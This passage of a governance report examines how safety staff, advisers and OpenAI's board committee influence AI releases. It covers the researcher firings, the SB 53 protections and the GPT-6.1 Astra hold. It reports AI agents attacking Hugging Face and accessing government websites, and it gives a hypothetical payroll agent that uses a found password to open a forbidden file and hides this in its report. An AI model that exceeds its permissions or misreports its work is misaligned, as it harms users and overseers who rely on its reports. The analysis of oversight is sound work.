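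2. What evidence counted? Sinha and Davis relied on professional judgement, and on underage characters the chief executive seems to have agreed with them. The case for parental controls failed in 2024. Questions from Reuters got the passages on children removed within weeks.

3. Who could override the objection, and did anyone record it? Zuckerberg reportedly wanted a policy less restrictive than the one staff had proposed, and a meeting summary recorded his reasons. The rejection of parental controls appears in a chat between two employees, who attributed it to him.

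4. Who could act after release, and how fast? Meta could change the written rules within the month. It took almost two years from the launch of the companions to withdraw them from teenagers.

5. What did the public learn? Meta published neither the original standards nor the revised ones. Reporters obtained the first version, and the staff's objections came out through a lawsuit. Under the New Mexico judgment, Meta must file a public report on its compliance twice a year.

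## What happens to safety staff and advisers who object

Ravi Sinha and Antigone Davis objected in writing to Meta's romantic chatbots, and outsiders learned of their objections only because a state sued the company. Safety staff take a risk when they object, because the executives they oppose usually control their budgets, projects and jobs. Staff who expect punishment may keep quiet, and their formal powers then make little difference.

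Fear can silence a whole team. If five employees know about a fault and each has a 50% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 20%, the chance that nobody reports it rises to 0.8^5, or about 33%. These figures are invented and assume that the five decide independently. If they have all watched the same dismissal, their decisions are correlated, which makes silence even more likely.

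At OpenAI, outside advisers opposed a plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT, and the company eventually shelved the plan. Later in 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who say the company was punishing them for their safety work. OpenAI denies this.

### Erotic conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI's council of outside advisers on well-being unanimously opposed the plan to allow erotic conversations, which Altman had announced in October 2025. One member warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Families were already suing OpenAI over suicides that followed conversations with GPT-4o.

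The council had no vote, and OpenAI put the project on hold indefinitely only after employees asked whether it fitted the company's mission and investors judged the reward too small for the risk. The age check also misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had some 100 million users under 18 each week, so as many as 12 million of them could have got through.

OpenAI could have tightened the age check, but probably only by turning away more adults. Suppose a stricter setting let through 2% of minors but also misclassified 10% of adults as minors. With 700 million adult users, 70 million people would have to prove their age some other way, such as by uploading an identity document, and many would refuse.

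The council's opposition alone does not seem to have persuaded OpenAI to shelve erotica. Investors had more leverage than the council because OpenAI depends on their money, and the error rate was hard to dispute because it described the company's own system. OpenAI was also turning to productivity tools and a "super app" built around ChatGPT, so it may have had less to lose by shelving erotica than it had in October. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor mattered.

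Still, the advice may have had some effect. OpenAI now wants long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it goes further, which sounds more like a well-being adviser's reason than an investor's. Employees and investors who had doubts could also point to the experts' unanimous objection. Outside advisers can be blunt because their careers don't depend on the company, but the company can easily ignore them.

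OpenAI has also only put the project on hold. It has discussed dropping it altogether, but if it resumes the project, the council will again be able only to advise.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In late 2024 OpenAI introduced models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, helps people check how a model reached a decision. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, hacked the software company Hugging Face, and OpenAI's researchers relied on the chain of thought to investigate the attack. Newer designs could let a model do more of its reasoning internally, where people can't read it.

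Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should keep the chain of thought open to monitoring, and Jasmine Wang co-authored it. All three then worked on safety at OpenAI. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes what they did there in the summer of 2026.

Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning, and discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI also authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He argued for giving METR more access, while Mia Glaese,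 the vice-president in charge of safety, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Wang had signed a public letter calling for slower AI development.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October. The researchers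 and Greenblatt all deny being the source of the leak.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and several oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a related request for clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

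OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. They said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Interviews and the researchers' posts give further details, some of which appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

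| Point in dispute | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with outsiders | Korbak says talking to METR was his job, and Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt | The three mishandled sensitive information, and not only in work with an outside evaluator |
| Signal | Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" | Staff had no approval to use Signal, but this was not the sole reason |
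| An executive's inbox | Wang says OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and that she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |
| Explanation | All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled | The company generally keeps employment matters private |
| Motive | They believe OpenAI punished them for their safety work | OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns |

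### What outsiders cannot verify

OpenAI had a legitimate secret to protect. Anthropic has given METR's staff access much like an employee's, but it also tells its own employees not to share model architectures with METR. An investigator who finds disappearing messages to a suspected leaker can't tell whether the conversation was innocent. But the missing messages don't prove a leak, and they might have cleared the researchers.

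If Signal was not the sole reason for the dismissals and access to the inbox was not a problem, OpenAI must have had another reason, which it has not made public. Its statement mentions "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). When TechCrunch asked which policies, OpenAI did not answer directly, as UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling* reports. An employer has good reason to keep such details from the public, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI would also withhold them from the researchers, as they say it did.

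The researchers' account is also incomplete. They describe their own intentions and what OpenAI told them in their exit meetings, but they can't know everything the investigators found. The best test would be to check whether OpenAI has kept a less outspoken employee who did the same things, but only OpenAI has the records needed.

In April 2024, OpenAI had dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers. The similarity between the cases makes the three researchers' suspicion understandable. But it is weak evidence of a pattern, because safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do and would often be investigated for leaks even at a company that treated everyone alike.

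The effect on other staff depends less on who is right. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. If the company had a good reason but keeps it secret, employees still can't tell what conduct to avoid, so their safest course is to stay away from outside researchers. thezvi argues that OpenAI's agreement with the letter proves little, because the company would have said the same thing whether or not it meant it. Clear written rules would be better evidence.

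### What followed the dismissals

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked for a promise that the company would not fire employees who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they requested answers by 13 November, although such a letter does not compel a company to reply.

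The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of the latest models during tests. According to the report, the executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, blames the attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

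OpenAI partly met the researchers' first request on 16 November by announcing agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its models from inside the company. Altman had promised employee-like access, and thezvi reports that all three dismissed researchers see the arrangement as a retreat from that promise. The assessors can't read the company's internal Slack, for example.

The rules on how assessors can talk to OpenAI staff matter most for employees who want to object. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, one of the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.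 An engineer who thinks her manager is hiding a failed test would have good reason not to contact Apollo. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was not giving assessors the access it had promised. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither man identified a specific request OpenAI had refused.

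### What protection an objector has

Speaking out used to be expensive for people leaving OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later made the first public allegation about the GPT-4 test in India, said he gave up equity in the company so that he could criticise it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. In 2024 he and other current and former employees asked AI companies for four protections, which Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* lists:

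- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board
- a culture that accepts open criticism
- no retaliation against employees who take their concerns to the public

That July, whistleblowers said they had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff*, 2024). In *Letter to OpenAI* (Senator Schatz's office), senators pointed out that the company required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict rules against retaliation, and asked whether it followed the same practices itself.

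OpenAI has since published a policy on raising concerns, and its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee use that policy to report a suspected breach of the framework. But an internal policy offers limited reassurance to an employee complaining about the leadership, because the people who apply it answer to that leadership.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, gives stronger protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. They can report a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause the harm in certain ways, such as by helping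 to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside safety groups. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

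An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for an injunction before trial, and recover legal fees if she wins. She must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which is older than SB 53, covers employees generally but protects only reports of suspected law-breaking. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's filing shows that Devin Kim, who lost his job before SB 53 took effect, relies on the older law in his suit against xAI. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* reports that xAI dismissed him days before he was due to present his safety findings to its leadership. Timing can be an employee's best evidence of retaliation, since managers rarely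 write down such a motive, but it doesn't prove that xAI fired Kim because of the presentation.

Neither SB 53 nor Section 1102.5 would have done much for the opponents of erotica in ChatGPT. The members of the well-being council were outside advisers, not employees. An employee who thought the feature was bad for users could not have used SB 53, because that harm falls outside its definition of a catastrophe. Section 1102.5 would have helped her only if she reasonably believed that the feature would break a law, such as one protecting children from sexual material. Otherwise, a California employer can generally dismiss someone for opposing a business decision.

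The three dismissed researchers would have a stronger claim, though it could still fail. People who investigate attacks by their employer's own agents plausibly count as covered employees under SB 53. Balesni's warnings to an executive might be protected reports if he identified a specific danger, though a court could find a proposal about future model designs too general. Korbak's conversations with METR are less likely to qualify, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI's management. SB 53 therefore offers weaker protection for talking to outside evaluators, which OpenAI and its critics both say they want staff to do.

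The anonymous channel would not have helped much either, because OpenAI's safety leaders already knew that Balesni and Korbak cared about the chain of thought and would probably have guessed who had written a complaint about it.

### Resignation as pressure

Safety staff who expect their objections to fail can resign and explain why in public. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he said that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, although the company had promised the team 20% of its total. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model and that it was "ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). By then OpenAI had announced that it was closing Leike's team and moving its work elsewhere in the company.

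Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a lot of attention in September 2026 when he resigned and warned that AI could wipe out humanity. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him. Soon afterwards, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed "pacing", which means slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research can keep up. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for this in July, so Coxon added to existing pressure. Endorsing slower development in general is also much easier than cancelling a particular launch.

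An employee can resign in protest only once, and then loses access to test results and internal meetings. The people who object most strongly are often the first to leave, which makes later objections less likely. The publication Transformer counted eight safety-minded people who left OpenAI in the months up to May 2024, including two whom OpenAI reportedly dismissed.

Staff have more power when many threaten to leave together, but they won't necessarily use it for safety. OpenAI's directors tried to remove Altman in 2023 but failed after 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him.

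### The five questions

1. Who could stop the release? OpenAI's leadership could, and it shelved erotic content before launch. The well-being council had a right to be consulted at most. Balesni, Korbak and Wang could argue about how OpenAI built and monitored its models, but no account gives them a veto over Astra.

2. What evidence counted? The failures of the age check, the doubts of staff and investors, and the council's advice all preceded the hold on erotica. OpenAI based the dismissals on an internal investigation and has not published its findings.

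3. Who could override the objection, and did anyone record it? The leadership was free to set aside the council's advice, and no published record explains how it weighed that advice. OpenAI says it agreed with the dismissed researchers' recommendations, so on paper it had no objection to override.

4. Who could act after release, and how fast? OpenAI halted the erotic feature before launch and had nothing to withdraw. The dismissals removed two people who had investigated the Hugging Face attack while the company was still reviewing its agents' activities and notifying the organisations they had affected.

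5. What did the public learn? Press reports revealed the council's opposition and the error rate of the age check. The researchers published their own account of the dismissals, and OpenAI responded with a general reason that outsiders can't check.

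## OpenAI's board safety committee and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra release

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), among others. The SSC belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and it can halt the release of a model. It formally has more power than any safety team or advisory council in the earlier cases, and its chair has testified that it delayed several releases. But its proceedings are confidential, and OpenAI has not explained what the SSC did in September 2026, when the company released one version of its most capable model, Astra, and held back the next.

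### From test results to a release

Decisions about OpenAI's most advanced models pass from the testing teams to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), then to the company's leadership, and finally to the SSC. The *Preparedness Framework* sets out most of this process. Its first version set up both the SAG and a dedicated Preparedness team in December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies.

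The testing teams check whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds. A model has High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A model has Critical capability if it could open up routes that didn't exist before, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too. Staff record their test results in a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report describes the safeguards and the evidence that they work.

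The SAG reads both reports and judges how much risk remains. It can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its protections. Under the framework, "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations", and the SSC oversees the leadership's decisions.

| Body | Its part in a release | Grade of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Testing teams | Measure capabilities and check safeguards | Consulted, through their reports |
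| SAG | Reviews the reports and makes a recommendation | Consulted, though the leadership can skip this step |
| Company leadership | Approves or rejects the recommendation | Decides, unless the board steps in |
| SSC | Oversees the decision and can require safeguards or a halt | A veto, and possibly a right to approve each release |

Suppose testers find that a new model can break into a well-defended network in 3 of 10 trials. The SAG recommends waiting a month for better filters, but the chief executive rejects the advice because he wants to launch on time. The SSC can still stop him, provided its members hear about the disagreement before the launch.

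OpenAI promised in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leadership would brief the SSC on safety tests for major releases. In this example, the leaders who had rejected the SAG's advice would give that briefing. OpenAI also promised the SSC regular contact with safety and security staff, who could give a different account. OpenAI's directors had no such check when, according to Helen Toner, Altman misinformed them about what the Deployment Safety Board had approved.

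### From an advisory group to a legal commitment

When the SSC began in 2024, it made recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. That September, after it spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes, the company turned it into an independent oversight committee and Altman left the committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

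OpenAI gave the SSC, "along with the full board", authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. That wording left it unclear whether the committee could order a delay by itself. One of the committee's early tasks was to review the safety criteria and test results for o1, a new model.

OpenAI was also trying to change its corporate structure to raise money more easily. It first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, pressed for a different plan. OpenAI agreed to create a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the PBC's directors.

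In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains the most detailed wording. It refers to the nonprofit as the NFP.

| Subject | Operative words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model | "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems" | The SSC can require safeguards or stop the release |
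| Approval | "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice" | The PBC needs the SSC's approval for actions relating to safety and security |
| Directors' duties | "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" | On safety and security, the PBC's directors may weigh only the mission |
| The chair's access | "full observation rights to attend all PBC Board and committee meetings" | Kolter can follow the PBC's discussions but has no vote there |
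| Resources | "the determination of the NFP Board" | If the two boards disagree about what support the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit decides |

The SSC holds a veto, since it can halt a model even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". It could still block a release if OpenAI relaxed its own thresholds. The 2025 framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

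If the SSC has only a power to halt releases, a model goes out on schedule unless the committee acts in time, whereas under a right to approve, the model waits until the committee approves it. The California agreement provides for both, but it defines the approval right by reference to OpenAI's "current practice", which the company has not described publicly. The PBC and the nonprofit were to set out the details in a contract, which OpenAI has not published either.

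The rule about directors' duties has two limits. First, a director can't argue that a two-month delay would cost the company a billion dollars, but he could argue that it would deprive doctors of a useful tool, even if he was really worried about the lost revenue. He could do so because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity. Second, the rule binds the PBC's board, but the chief executive or a designee makes the ordinary release decisions under the *Preparedness Framework*.

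In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. They mainly made those powers harder to remove. OpenAI must give the California attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, a San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, said the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role", according to LAist.

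### What Kolter said under oath

In that November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He gave more detail on 12 May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, quotes him from the transcript as saying, "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He added that on many other occasions the SSC had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back.

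Kolter's testimony is better evidence than any policy document because he gave it under oath and described delays that had actually happened. The phrase "final review" also suggests that at least some models had to wait for the SSC, which is consistent with it having a right to approve them. No other safety body discussed so far has such a record. The Deployment Safety Board reportedly approved only one of three changes to GPT-4, but nobody has said how long the other two had to wait.

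Kolter did not name the models, and neither the length of the delays nor the reasons for them are public. A two-day delay to finish a document would have mattered little to OpenAI, while a two-month delay to retrain a model would have been a real sacrifice. He described requests rather than orders, so his testimony doesn't show what happens when the SSC orders something that the leadership resists. OpenAI's executives may not have pushed back because they accept the committee's authority, or because it has asked only for things they were willing to give. Kolter also had some reason to present the arrangement as working well, since he is a director of OpenAI's nonprofit and was testifying at a trial about the company's conduct.

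The delays caused by questions may be the more important part of his evidence. Suppose the SSC asks how a model behaves in conversations longer than 100 messages, and the tests take ten days. The launch is delayed that long without a vote or a formal objection, so the chief executive has no decision to override. A part-time committee can do this often without a confrontation. But outsiders cannot tell whether a delay prevented harm or was caused by slow paperwork.

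### The committee's independence and resources

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report rates OpenAI as complying with its promise that the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt releases, but is much more critical of the SSC's independence and its capacity to oversee the company. The report's five signatories work for Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, two groups that have campaigned for stricter control of OpenAI. They acknowledge that much of the relevant information isn't public, so parts of their case rest on the absence of evidence.

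They object first to the overlap between the nonprofit's board and the PBC's. When they wrote, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not sit on both. The other SSC members could therefore help plan a launch as company directors and later have to judge it as committee members. The rule that only the mission counts reduces the legal conflict, since it applies to them in both roles, but it is still socially awkward to block a plan that one's colleagues have already discussed and supported. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in 2026, also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

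No public evidence was found that the SSC has any staff of its own, and its members are part-time. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a safety update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October 2026, a system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and the launch of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, all within a month. If a member had 16 hours a month for the committee, that would leave about five hours for each item, with no time for incidents. That is enough to read a summary but not to check whether the tests behind it were any good.

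OpenAI has published no answer to the criticism about staff, but the agreements contain a remedy. If the nonprofit reasonably needs researchers or access to models for its work, the PBC must provide them free of charge, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. If the SSC has no staff, the nonprofit's board has either not asked for any or not insisted. Nearly all of that board's directors also served on the PBC's board, which may help explain the shortage. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain fairly objects that this description leaves out the oversight OpenAI had promised.

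Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly which decisions count as relating to "safety and security". Releasing a model that can write computer viruses obviously does. It's less clear whether the SSC must approve a contract with the Pentagon, a long training run, or a change that makes ChatGPT more flattering. Kolter told O'Brien that his committee dealt with mental health as well as catastrophic risks, so he, at least, reads the phrase broadly. But OpenAI promised the committee briefings only on major releases, so it may never hear about a small update that affects millions of people.

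The report also criticises the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI had not updated since April 2025 despite promising to review it at least once a year. The text therefore predates the PBC and omits the SSC's power to halt a release that meets the thresholds. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in breach of its own safety plan, a breach that would violate California's SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that the group thought OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. California's attorney general would not say whether he was investigating. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 drops some of the earlier commitments, according to Not For Private Gain.

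It is also not publicly known whether the SSC knew of earlier warning signs when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

OpenAI answered part of this criticism on 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. Christiano helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, and worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests, and advised the US government on AI. *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

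In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and described these figures as subjective beliefs. He wants outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the SSC's confidentiality makes that difficult.

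Christiano's arrival gives the nonprofit a second director who is not on the PBC's board. Delaware required two such directors, including the SSC's chair, within a year, so its condition is met. California requires "at least one *current* NFP director", besides the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, when OpenAI signed, Christiano would not qualify and an existing director would have to leave the PBC's board. Under either reading, he adds a director without a role in the business, which is the clause's purpose.

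Christiano knows enough about training methods to question a technical report closely, which may partly make up for the missing staff. But he can't repeat the tests himself, and his expertise doesn't add to the decisions that reach the committee.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. The *Preparedness Framework* then required safeguards during the model's development, but didn't specify what they should be. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, and Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising them instead.

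Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also kept a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. On 1 September, its officials told reporters that Astra needed extra layers of protection during development and release, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026).

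OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. It limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The SSC had the final say on releasing models such as Astra, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, but the article doesn't describe how the committee used that power. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's safety incidents, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for his view of the company's approach to safety.

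The SSC may have made the restrictions a condition of its approval, or it may have accepted a plan that the leadership had already made. The committee can require limits on access, but they are also an obvious step for any company whose product could help criminals break into computer networks, so the restrictions don't show who asked for them. Christiano joined the SSC six days after the release began and had no part in the decision as a member.

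The committee's judgement mattered more than usual with Astra because the framework had no established standard for the Critical level. Members could not just ask whether staff had followed a standard, as they could for a model with High capability. Someone had to decide what was safe enough, with a launch only weeks away. A published explanation of that decision would reveal more about the SSC's real authority than the wording of its powers does.

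### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and had a similar problem with how it reported its work to the user, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

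Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Suppose an accountant asks an AI agent to finish a payroll report, but the agent doesn't have permission to open one of the files. A lazy agent stops there, while an overeager one finds a colleague's password in an old email, opens the file and finishes the report. If it tells the accountant only that the report is ready, she has no reason to suspect a problem. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so the training may have made it more persistent but less restrained.

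Even a low error rate would matter in a widely used product. If the agent exceeded its permissions in one task out of 10,000, and customers gave it 5 million tasks a day, it would do so 500 times a day. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real rate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but pointed out that the available information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

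In April 2025 OpenAI launched a sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. The next month it promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. It seems to have kept that promise with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back because of the model's behaviour, even though Astra did better than its predecessors on a quality that customers want.

OpenAI also had less to lose by waiting than it might have had. Its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had been on the market for less than four weeks, and it released a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October. The company was under heavy public pressure too. It had just disclosed that its models had accessed two US government websites, and executives from several AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day. These circumstances don't show that the safety reasons were false, but they make the decision only moderate evidence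 of what OpenAI would do if it had no other new model and a rival was about to launch one.

The public record does not show who made the decision. Jain explained the reasons on behalf of the company, and CBS News attributes the choice to OpenAI. Under the *Preparedness Framework* the leadership decides, perhaps on the SAG's advice, but the framework mainly covers dangerous capabilities, and Jain described faults of behaviour. The SSC could have halted the model on any safety ground. If Jain's team could refuse approval itself, OpenAI's safety staff have gained a power they lacked in 2025. If Altman made the decision after hearing from Jain, the team was still only consulted, and he agreed with it. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the delay but said that outsiders needed a way to determine how OpenAI made such decisions, and that the decisions shouldn't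 depend only on a voluntary process.

Much of the discussion calls the release "cancelled", which may also be too strong. In November OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model "when we need more time to meet our safety standards", which does not rule out a later release.

### Who prepares the evidence

The SSC and the leadership depend on others to test the models, and OpenAI reorganised that work in the summer of 2026. The Financial Times and OpenAI still disagree about whether the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The dispute is partly about wording, since both describe separate senior staff in charge of subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that the newspaper has not withdrawn its report and that nobody appears to have lost a job.

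Constantin's main concern is that no single team now has an overview of the risks. Separate teams could each find a model acceptable and miss a danger that arises from a combination of skills. For example, a model might be able both to plan a dangerous biology experiment and to steal the restricted data the experiment needs by hacking. Jain or the SAG could still combine the teams' findings, which makes the SAG's review more important than it was when one team prepared the whole assessment.

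OpenAI said in November 2026 that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, but it doesn't identify who makes them or which ones must go to either body.

The word "may" could be innocent, since the post covers everything from small experiments to public launches, and reviewing every experiment would waste senior staff's time. But the sentence also applies to the release of a major new model, where an optional review is a poor safeguard and is weaker than the right of approval in the California agreement. A blog post can't cancel that agreement, but employees can't tell from this one whether a launch needs the SAG's review. OpenAI could fix this by adding a sentence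 that lists the decisions that always require review.

### Control Room and the power to stop research

OpenAI has given a clearer account of how it can stop a model during research. On 9 November 2026 it announced Control Room, a system that tracks research jobs and can cut off the models they use. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

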